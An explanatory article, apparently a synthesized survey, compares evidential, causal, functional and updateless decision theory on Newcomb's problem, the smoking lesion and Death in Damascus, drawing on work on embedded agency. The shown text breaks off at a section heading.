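# Newcomb's Problem, Counterlogical Mugging and Troll Bridge as Tests of Decision Theories for Embedded Agents

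## What do these problems test, and what is an embedded agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. The field has several rival theories that lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, so philosophers and computer scientists compare them on short invented problems where the choices differ. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, is the best known. Counterlogical Mugging and Troll Bridge are more recent, and both concern agents that reason about mathematics or about their own programs.

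### Expected utility and what it leaves out

The theories share a starting point, expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. Life aboard is worth 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100. In general, for an act A and possible states of the world S,

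EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S),

where p(S) is the probability of the state and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in that state.

The formula works on a table of acts and states, and somebody has to fill in the table. That is harmless with the boat, because moving aboard does not make the hull any sounder. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a student for whom it matters a great deal. She is deciding whether to study for an exam, and her utilities are these:

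| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

In both columns she does better by not studying, by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. If she uses the same probability of passing for both rows, studying will look worse whatever that probability is. Her mistake is ignoring that studying changes the probability. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study.

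The formula did not tell her to use two probabilities. She had to judge what would happen if she studied and what would happen if she didn't, although she will do only one of these. A claim about what would happen if something were true, when it may not be, is called a counterfactual. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conclude that maximizing expected utility does not determine the best act unless the agent also has a method for constructing counterfactuals. The difficulty is clearest for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will output exactly one act. To choose by expected utility, it must also assign a value to worlds in which it outputs something else, but there are no such worlds given the program and its input.

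Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent condition on each act, as if it had just learned that it was doing it, and choose the act with the highest resulting expected utility. Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. Functional decision theory (FDT), set out in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes, wherever that function is computed. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which began with Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent choose the policy that was best according to its prior and follow it whatever it then observes.

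In the definition of UDT, a prior is the probabilities an agent assigns before it has observed anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, so an agent with two acts and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies to choose from. A UDT agent therefore evaluates whole policies instead of single acts, and it does so using its prior instead of probabilities updated on what it has observed.

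None of this makes a difference for the student. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever the agent's act is correlated only with events that the act causes. Choosing a policy in advance also usually leads to the same act as deciding on the spot.

### Why the problems are so small

To separate the theories, we need a case where something correlates with the act without being an effect of it, or where the best policy requires an act that looks bad when the time comes. Real cases tend to be messy, and people who disagree about them may just be disagreeing about the facts. An invented problem avoids this by stipulating the facts. Schwarz concedes that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and that nobody ever faces it, but he says philosophers care about it because it cleanly raises the general question of whether rational choice depends on the notion of cause at all.

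Programmers use small test cases for much the same reason. The fault is easier to find when a program crashes on one line of input than when it crashes on a thousand pages. Soares and Fallenstein want a formal procedure that identifies the best available act in any situation, so a failure in a rare case still counts, and the rare cases are the informative ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make a similar point about the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Their concern is that natural-looking formal accounts of choice get even this wrong, not that intelligent machines will someday be unable to pick up the larger bill. Since the agent knows everything relevant, the trouble must lie in the account.

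A programmer knows what output a software test should give, but decision theorists often dispute the right answer to a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares score a theory by how much utility its followers would get on average if they faced the problem repeatedly. Someone can, however, design a problem to favour any rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If a reliable predictor pays a fortune to exactly the agents that follow this rule, they get rich, but that is no reason to adopt it. They accept this point and reply that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for the decision procedure they use, and fair if it rewards them for what they do or for what someone predicts they will do.

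Not everyone accepts where they draw that line. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek favours CDT and grants the verdicts of FDT's supporters only for the sake of discussion. A low payoff in one of these problems therefore counts against a theory only if there is also an argument that a better theory would have earned more.

### Agents inside the world

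A tidy problem statement also hides a difference between its writer and the agent. The writer stands outside the situation and can imagine putting in one agent after another to see how each does. Demski and Garrabrant point out that by then the writer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they call "most of the work". An agent inside the situation is not given this division.

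"Embedded Agency" uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one embedded in it. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to change.

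Alexei has a well-developed mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealized learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the acts with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it cannot represent itself as part of any of the computable environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a Cartesian dualist, an agent that believes it is dealing with the world from outside.

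Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on, is smaller than it, and can reason about herself as one of its parts. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents.

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment from 2002 in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Nobody had listed those tracks as an input.
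- They are smaller than their environment. Emmy cannot store one exact model of her world, let alone every way it might be. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a large set of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, and many of its guarantees require the true world to be in the set from the beginning.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves. This includes working out what they are about to do.
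- They consist of the same kind of parts as everything around them. A robot's processor can overheat, for instance, and some decisions take more computation than others, so the process of choosing has side effects of its own.

The features overlap. A world much larger than the agent has room for copies of the agent, and once there are copies, it is no longer obvious where the agent's output channel ends.

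The main consequence for decision theory is that Emmy has no ready-made function from her acts to outcomes. Choosing by expected utility means finding the act a that maximizes some function f(a). Alexei has such a function because his game maps each act to an outcome. Emmy's act is just another fact about the world, and only one act ever happens, so she will observe only one value of f and has to construct the others.

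Her self-knowledge can make this harder. If she can work out from her own program that she will take one act, then supposing she takes another means supposing something she can refute, and almost anything may seem to follow. Other agents cause a separate problem. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot whose exact duplicate has had the same experiences should choose as though it were steering both. If it should, f(a) has to include what the duplicate does; otherwise, the duplicate's behaviour stays fixed while a varies. The best act may depend on the answer, even though the physical facts are the same either way.

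One possible solution is to put the agent into its own model, so that it predicts its own acts along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct version with AIXI. They considered an environment that only repeats the agent's last act back to it, and proved that for some sequences of acts the modified agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one fixes this in deterministic environments. The proof relies on an adversary to choose the acts, though, and whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself remains open.

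Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have more success with a related design in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents treat their own acts as evidence about what similar agents will do, and end up reasoning much as EDT recommends. The researchers use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle to give these agents a prior that covers worlds containing agents like themselves. Demski and Garrabrant had already objected that agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power, which Emmy doesn't have.

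### Uncertainty about what follows

Limited computing power creates logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. Ordinary probability theory leaves this out because it gives every logical truth probability 1. An ideal Bayesian agent therefore knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and if it has its own source code, it already knows what it will do. But a person can know the definition of pi without knowing its billionth digit. The definition determines the digit, so the standard theory gives one value probability 1 and the other nine probability 0, while someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give each about one in ten.

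Mathematical uncertainty is hard to fit into probability theory. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could start with inconsistent probabilities and correct them each time it proves something, but Demski and Garrabrant report that beliefs revised in this way swing back and forth instead of settling. When Dai first described UDT, he assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities, and listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

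Newcomb's problem tests how a decision theory handles copies and predictions of the agent. A predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, and the theories disagree about whether the agent should reason as if its choice also determined the forecast. In Counterlogical Mugging, a bet depends on a digit of pi, and the agent has to decide how much its earlier uncertainty about mathematics should still matter once it knows the digit. Troll Bridge tests the agent's reasoning about its own logic, which leads it by valid steps to conclude that a safe bridge will explode if it crosses.

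## Why do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem?

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

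| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent knows these rules and how often the predictor has been right, but not what it forecast this time. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states some conditions that other writers usually leave out: the agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, she cares only about the money, and she will never play again, so she gains nothing by building a reputation as a one-boxer.

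Nozick reported that people split almost evenly on the problem, and that many on each side thought the other side was being silly. Philosophers were still divided when Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 1,071 responses on Newcomb's problem, leaving out people who skipped it or did not know it well enough. Of those who responded, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% one box and 31% some other answer. (Respondents could pick more than one.) Two-boxing was more common among the 48 decision theorists who responded, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. In the 2009 survey, 31% of all philosophers chose two boxes and 21% chose one, but these figures are hard to compare with those from 2020 because they include people who did not know the problem.

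### What the two theories compute

The student deciding whether to study for her exam had to use a different probability of passing for each act, because studying makes passing more likely. Newcomb's problem separates two reasons for doing this. The agent's choice is good evidence about what is in the opaque box, but it has no effect on what is in there. EDT and CDT differ over which of these facts should set the probabilities:

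EDT: EU(A) = Σ p(S | A) × u(A, S)

CDT: EU(A) = Σ p(S | do(A)) × u(A, S)

Here p(S | A) is the probability of state S given that the agent does A, and p(S | do(A)) is the probability S would have if something outside the situation set the act to A without changing anything the act does not cause.

Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. An EDT agent calculates:

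- One box: r × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000

With r = 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005.

A CDT agent starts from her probability q that the opaque box is full. Her act does not affect the contents, so she uses the same q in both rows:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
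- Both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one for every value of q, and r does not appear in the calculation. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

EDT's threshold is only slightly above 0.5 because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.55. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, and that opinions would divide only when it was almost certain to be right. Neal thinks he was mistaken, and many later writers discuss the problem with a predictor that is 90% accurate. An EDT agent would not take both boxes at 60%, since she values the opaque box alone at $600,000 and both boxes at $401,000.

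These figures make the strong assumption that r is the agent's own probability, given everything she knows about herself. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore work out that her opaque box is empty before she chooses, so an EDT agent in her place would also take both. The two theories disagree only if the agent's choice gives her evidence about the box that she couldn't get from the rest of what she knows.

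### Dominance and "why ain'cha rich?"

The simplest argument for two-boxing compares the payoffs in each state of the opaque box. If the box is full, taking both gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets $1,000 instead of nothing. An act that does better in every state dominates the other, and it seems that nobody should choose a dominated act. Nozick illustrated the argument by imagining a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes in either case.

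The obvious reply is that the student could use the same argument to justify not studying. Causal decision theorists therefore restrict dominance reasoning to states that the act does not influence. This rules out the student's argument but allows the two-boxer's. A one-boxer can still ask why influence should be the test, since this is what the two sides disagree about. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the restricted principle and defend two-boxing with a different one, which connects rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

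One-boxers' favourite argument is to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers get $900,000 on average and two-boxers get $101,000. An agent who takes both boxes has no reason to expect to be an exception.

Two-boxers accept these averages. They reply that most people who took both boxes faced an empty one, and that no choice open to them at that point would have made them rich. The people who took one box mostly faced $1,000,000, and all of them could have left with $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this view, on which the predictor simply rewards irrationality, to the philosopher James Joyce. They answer that it assumes one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute, and that the problem is fair by their test.

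Causal and evidential decision theorists compare different groups of agents. Causal decision theorists compare agents who faced the same box contents, where two-boxers always get $1,000 more, while evidential decision theorists compare everyone who played, where one-boxers get much more on average. Both comparisons are correct, so each side has to argue that its own is the right one for choosing an act. Much of the later debate uses other examples to make that argument.

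### The smoking lesion

In the example critics most often use against EDT, the agent's choice is again evidence of something it does not cause. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, set in an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it lung cancer, which is always fatal. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

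The stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent smokes, since smoking gives her $1,000 and doesn't change her risk of cancer. For an EDT agent, smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. If that evidence raises her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point, she doesn't smoke, giving up $1,000 to avoid bad news about something she can't change. That looks like a plain mistake. Neal knows of nobody who disputes that the agent should smoke, not even the philosopher Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders.

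EDT's supporters usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or tickle. An agent who notices her craving can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Once she has taken the craving into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so p(cancer | smoke) and p(cancer | don't smoke) are equal and EDT also recommends smoking.

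Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following the version of EDT produced by the tickle defence smokes but also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so this version can't be used to defend one-boxing. Ahmed says instead that an agent who can feel a tickle isn't facing a genuine smoking lesion problem. Neal suspects that people judge that the agent should smoke because they understand the causal story, and only then look for a way to reach the same answer without mentioning causes.

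The defence also depends on how the lesion works. Neal describes a world in which everybody wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about smoking and cancer, and people differ only in the rule they use to decide. People with the lesion tend to use a rule like CDT and smoke, while those without it tend to use a rule like EDT and abstain. No craving distinguishes the two groups, and the agent gets no evidence about her lesion until she decides, so an EDT agent would abstain.

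Both Ahmed and Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, had considered a lesion of this kind and dismissed it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree for these people, so the lesion could not be working through their choice of theory. Neal replies that we can also imagine a world where everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that a rational agent's decision rule is fixed by her rationality, so a lesion could not alter it. This would hold if nobody made mistakes about decision theory, but as Neal says, the history of Newcomb's problem shows that careful people make such mistakes and persist in them for decades.

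Neal thinks the agent should still smoke in this version. He argues that if we noticed that sensible people get cancer more often than foolish ones, it would be strange to start acting foolishly as a precaution. He admits that he is appealing to intuition and that a committed EDT supporter could abstain. That supporter would then have to explain why the agent should smoke when the lesion affects her cravings but abstain when it affects her reasoning.

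### What structural equations add

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes these stories as structural equations, which make it easier to track where each correlation comes from. Structural equations are a tool from statistics, and each one states how one variable gets its value from its causes. In the smoking lesion problem, the first equation determines whether a person has the lesion, and the second determines whether she smokes, given the lesion and other factors. The third determines whether she gets cancer, and the fourth determines her utility.

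EDT and CDT calculate expected utility from these equations in different ways. EDT uses E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who in fact do a. Smokers are more likely to have the lesion, so this average mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the lesion, which statisticians call confounding. CDT uses E(U(a)). To calculate it, we replace the equation for smoking with the value a for everybody and leave the lesion equation unchanged.

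Sjölander also complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. He proposes measuring a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to adopt it, perhaps through education. By this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT in the smoking lesion problem, provided the agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do.

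Newcomb's problem can break the second condition. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecast both and 0 if it forecast one. Her payoff is

U = 1,000 × A + 1,000,000 × (1 − Y).

The act does not influence the forecast, because the forecast came first. But the agent's decision theory may influence both the act and the forecast. A predictor that studies her body language or neural activity might pick up signs of how she makes decisions. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. If everyone switched from EDT to CDT, each agent would gain $1,000 from the transparent box and lose an average of Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one. Agents therefore earn more on average under CDT only if Δ is below 0.001.

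So the predictor's accuracy does not settle which theory does better on this measure. A predictor could be 90% accurate by using facts such as age and place of birth, which would not change if someone taught the agent a new decision theory. Δ is then zero, and CDT does better. If the forecast follows the theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT does much better. The break-even value of Δ is very close to zero, however. Suppose the predictor gives even a little weight to whether someone has taken a philosophy course, and the policy-maker spreads CDT through philosophy courses. That could be enough to make EDT the better theory to teach. This does not tell an agent who is already facing the boxes what to do, because she has already been taught and the forecast has already been made.

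### A version that someone could run

In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection Ahmed edited, Spencer calls the familiar version "fantastical", and Ahmed and Schwarz call it science fiction. One-boxers and two-boxers can then say that intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. Neal tries to remove this excuse. EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, and an ordinary statistician could probably do better than that.

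Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and records how often members of each category take one box. A category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These traits only need to correlate with the choice, and some may have no effect on it. Neal thinks the categories almost certainly differ in how often their members take one box, since groups of people differ at least slightly in almost everything they do.

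In one of his examples, the population is split into two categories. The first contains 80% of people, of whom 5% would take one box. The second contains the other 20%, of whom 55% would. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. It can raise the first figure and lower the second until both are 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and a random 13.9% of the first. At that accuracy, an EDT agent values one box at $770,000 and both boxes at $231,000.

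The hard part is finding out how people in each category would choose, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money. The predictor therefore has to deceive some people first. It tells a sample of people that it predicts with a certain accuracy, perhaps bribing others to pose as satisfied earlier participants, and watches what they choose. If it can't reach that accuracy using the data, it tries a lower figure with a new sample. Once the advertised and achievable accuracies match, it can run the actual experiment, and what participants believe about its accuracy will be true. Neal does not expect anybody to do this, for practical, ethical and financial reasons, but his argument requires only that it be possible without magic or future technology.

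Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir came fairly close to staging Newcomb's problem in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program, which did not actually exist, had analysed their earlier choices in the session and predicted whether they would take one box or two. One box held 20 points and the other might hold 250. Sixty-five percent took one box. The experimenters afterwards found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, but they tested it on the same 40 people they had used to find it, so it would probably be less accurate for other people. The stakes were also only about a dollar, which gave people little reason to think hard.

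Neal's participants must also believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to them. If someone knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing new about the box from her own choice, and EDT agrees with CDT. If she does not know her category, the problem works as intended. Neal calculated several cases in between for a predictor with 70% accuracy. Someone who knows her category but not how its members tend to choose should still put the accuracy at exactly 70% if there are two categories of equal size and she has the same prior beliefs about both. If one category contains 90% of people and she is in the other, her estimate falls to about 62% under Neal's uniform prior. EDT still takes one box at 62%, so it still disagrees with CDT. Real people know much more about themselves, such as that they had an unusual upbringing or have just thought of a clever argument, and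 Neal concedes that some of them could reasonably decide they are exceptions.

### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal argues that the agent in his realistic version should take both boxes. He works up to that version through cases that change one feature at a time. The first is the ordinary smoking lesion, the second is the lesion that affects people's decision rule, and the third, which he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, has the boxes but no individual forecast.

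In the impersonal problem, the predictor estimates what share of the whole population would take one box. If it is more than half, every participant gets a full opaque box; otherwise every participant gets an empty one. Suppose a participant knows that 80% of people choose the same way but does not know which way. She starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability, and she thinks of herself as typical. If she takes one box, her probability that most people do the same is

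0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Her choice is therefore as informative as it would be with an individual predictor of 80% accuracy, so an EDT agent takes one box. But the opaque box has the same contents for everyone in this population. If it is full, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population, so a one-boxer can't use the "why aren't you rich?" argument against them.

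A defender of EDT could compare populations instead, since people in mostly one-boxing populations do end up rich. This is close to what Sjölander's policy-maker wants to know. The comparison is less clearly useful to a single participant, whose choice does not move her from one population to another. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. He concludes that purely self-interested agents should defect and not vote, just as they should take both boxes.

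Neal finally returns to individual forecasts. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, favourite books and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but the agent does not know why. The predictor may have seen church membership lists, library records or everyone's bowling scores. Neal says that if the agent knew which causes connected her choice to the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as she would smoke if she knew all about the lesion. Since this holds for every possible set of causes, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she does not know which set is real. He suspects that one-boxing appeals to people because there are too many possible causes to picture clearly. Shafir and Tversky had called the sort of reasoning that leads people to one-box under uncertainty "quasi-magical thinking".

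This is the dominance argument again, with possible causal histories in place of box contents, and Ahmed rejects it for that reason. He was answering the philosopher John Pollock, who had imagined that a single gene explains the predictor's success. After a genetic test, the agent would know what was in the box and would take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock inferred that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes her problem, because her act is evidence about the box only before the test. Anyone who insists that this change makes no difference is assuming that EDT is wrong.

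The reply is consistent, but it commits EDT to an odd attitude to information. If half of all people have each version of the gene, an agent who takes the test will take both boxes and can expect $501,000 on average. If she stays ignorant and takes one box with a 90% accurate predictor, she expects $900,000 by EDT's calculation. She should therefore pay to avoid a free test, although the test changes nothing in the boxes. (Neal has an EDT agent paying for the corresponding test in his lesion case, but on these figures she should do the opposite.)

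The chain of cases does not refute a consistent evidentialist, who would abstain from smoking in Neal's second case. It is a bigger problem for people who would smoke there and still take one box, because they need to name a relevant difference between the two decisions. FDT's supporters answer that a good predictor contains a model of the agent's reasoning and a lesion doesn't. But a predictor that only counts how categories of people behave has no such model either, so it isn't obvious that this answer works against Neal's version.

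### When the predictor simulates the agent

Neal reaches the opposite verdict for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that it could not be right 99.99% of the time by relying on categories, because a person's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks while she is working out the odds. The predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and simulate her thoughts and surroundings before filling the boxes. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, though a fairly good one may be possible.

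He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which an accurate simulation of someone's thoughts is itself conscious. The simulated person would then have the same experience as the real one, and an agent looking at the boxes could not tell which of the two she is. Her choice has different effects in each case. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal assumes that even as a simulation she would want the real participant to do well. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

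0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent therefore takes one box. So does an EDT agent, who calculates the advantage as $999,000 × r. The result does not depend much on the probability being one half. With these payoffs, a CDT agent takes one box if she thinks the probability that she is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand.

If several simulations are running, randomizing can earn more than always taking one box. Neal finds that when the predictor follows the majority of three simulations, the best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983. The gain is only eight cents, but it shows that the real participant and her simulations are separate choosers who need not all do the same thing.

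Neal uses this case to explain away the appeal of one-boxing. Most people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. If a predictor could be that accurate only through simulation, CDT would also recommend one-boxing, so the intuition would not support EDT. When the predictor works from categories, CDT takes both boxes, which Neal also thinks is right.

Neal's argument has two weak points. First, an agent who may be a simulation does not know that the boxes have already been filled, so she may not be facing Newcomb's problem as Nozick described it. Neal accepts this, and says that on a strict reading there is no valid Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor. Second, CDT's answer depends on her uncertainty about whether she is a simulation. If she were certain that she was the real participant, perhaps because she believed that simulations have no experiences,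 or if as a simulation she would not care about the real participant, CDT would again recommend taking both boxes, even though the predictor was just as accurate.

Many of the practical obstacles to prediction disappear for a computer program, because someone can forecast its choice perfectly by running an exact copy first on a faster machine with the same inputs. Neal leaves open whether a program should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two minds or one. An FDT agent doesn't need to answer that question. She takes one box because the copy computes the same function as she does, whether or not she is unsure which of the two she is.

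## What does functional decision theory change?

Suppose someone types 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Both will show 7336. Neither affects the other, but a person who has seen the Paris answer also knows the Tokyo answer, and it would be odd for her to imagine the Paris answer being different while the Tokyo answer stayed the same. Under FDT, an agent thinks about her own choices in this way. If a predictor has an accurate model of how she decides, the model and her brain compute the same answer, so when she imagines choosing differently, she should imagine the model's answer changing too.

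Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A predictor whose model contains errors still depends on the agent's function, but less tightly. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) likewise treats all implementations of a function as giving identical results, even in counterfactuals.

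### The formula

In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, a CDT agent computes

CDT(P, G, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and an FDT agent computes

FDT(P, G, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, x is what she has observed, V is the value of the outcome, and argmaxₐ picks out the available act a with the highest expected V. As before, "do" means setting a variable by hand and recalculating only what is downstream of it.

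The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever FDT outputs when it runs on P, G and x. The agent can have this variable without yet knowing its value. The self-reference causes no problem, because the logician Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the function that produces it. They also respond differently to observations. A CDT agent conditions on what she sees. An FDT agent instead changes which variable she intervenes on, moving to the one for her function's output given that observation. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but they say this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.)

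### Newcomb's problem on the new graph

A CDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from her predisposition to both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the box together determine the payoff. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from her predisposition to the act, so the forecast does not change.

In the FDT agent's graph, the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition. She intervenes there, above the point where the arrows to the act and the forecast separate. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the calculation goes like this:

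1. She sets the output to "one box". Following the first arrow, she takes one box.
2. Following the second arrow, the predictor forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99.
3. The expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.
4. She starts again with the output set to "both boxes". She now takes both, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01.
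5. The expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.

She therefore takes one box. Even when she is almost certain that she will do so, and about 99% sure that the box is full, she doesn't switch to taking both for the extra $1,000. For her to take both, her function would have to return a different output, and the predictor would then probably have left the box empty. When she imagines choosing differently, she imagines that the predictor would probably have forecast that choice, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

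This is also how Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument. They compare the two-boxer, who holds the forecast fixed while varying the act, to someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 when 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. They add that every way of constructing counterfactuals has its own version of dominance, so dominance can't tell us which way is right. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a referee report that he turned into a blog post, rejects the comparison. He says that when a causal decision theorist imagines someone taking one box, she imagines a person whose decision function outputs one-boxing, which is not impossible.

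Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT's counterfactuals lead to worse mistakes in Death in Damascus. Death, a perfect predictor, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent who expects to be in one city would rather be in the other. If she settles on some probability of going to each, she still treats Death's location as independent of hers, so she acts as if she had at least a 50% chance of surviving. She therefore turns down a truly random coin offered for $1, even though it would actually give her a 50% chance. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT goes wrong in such cases.

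### The lesion and the desert

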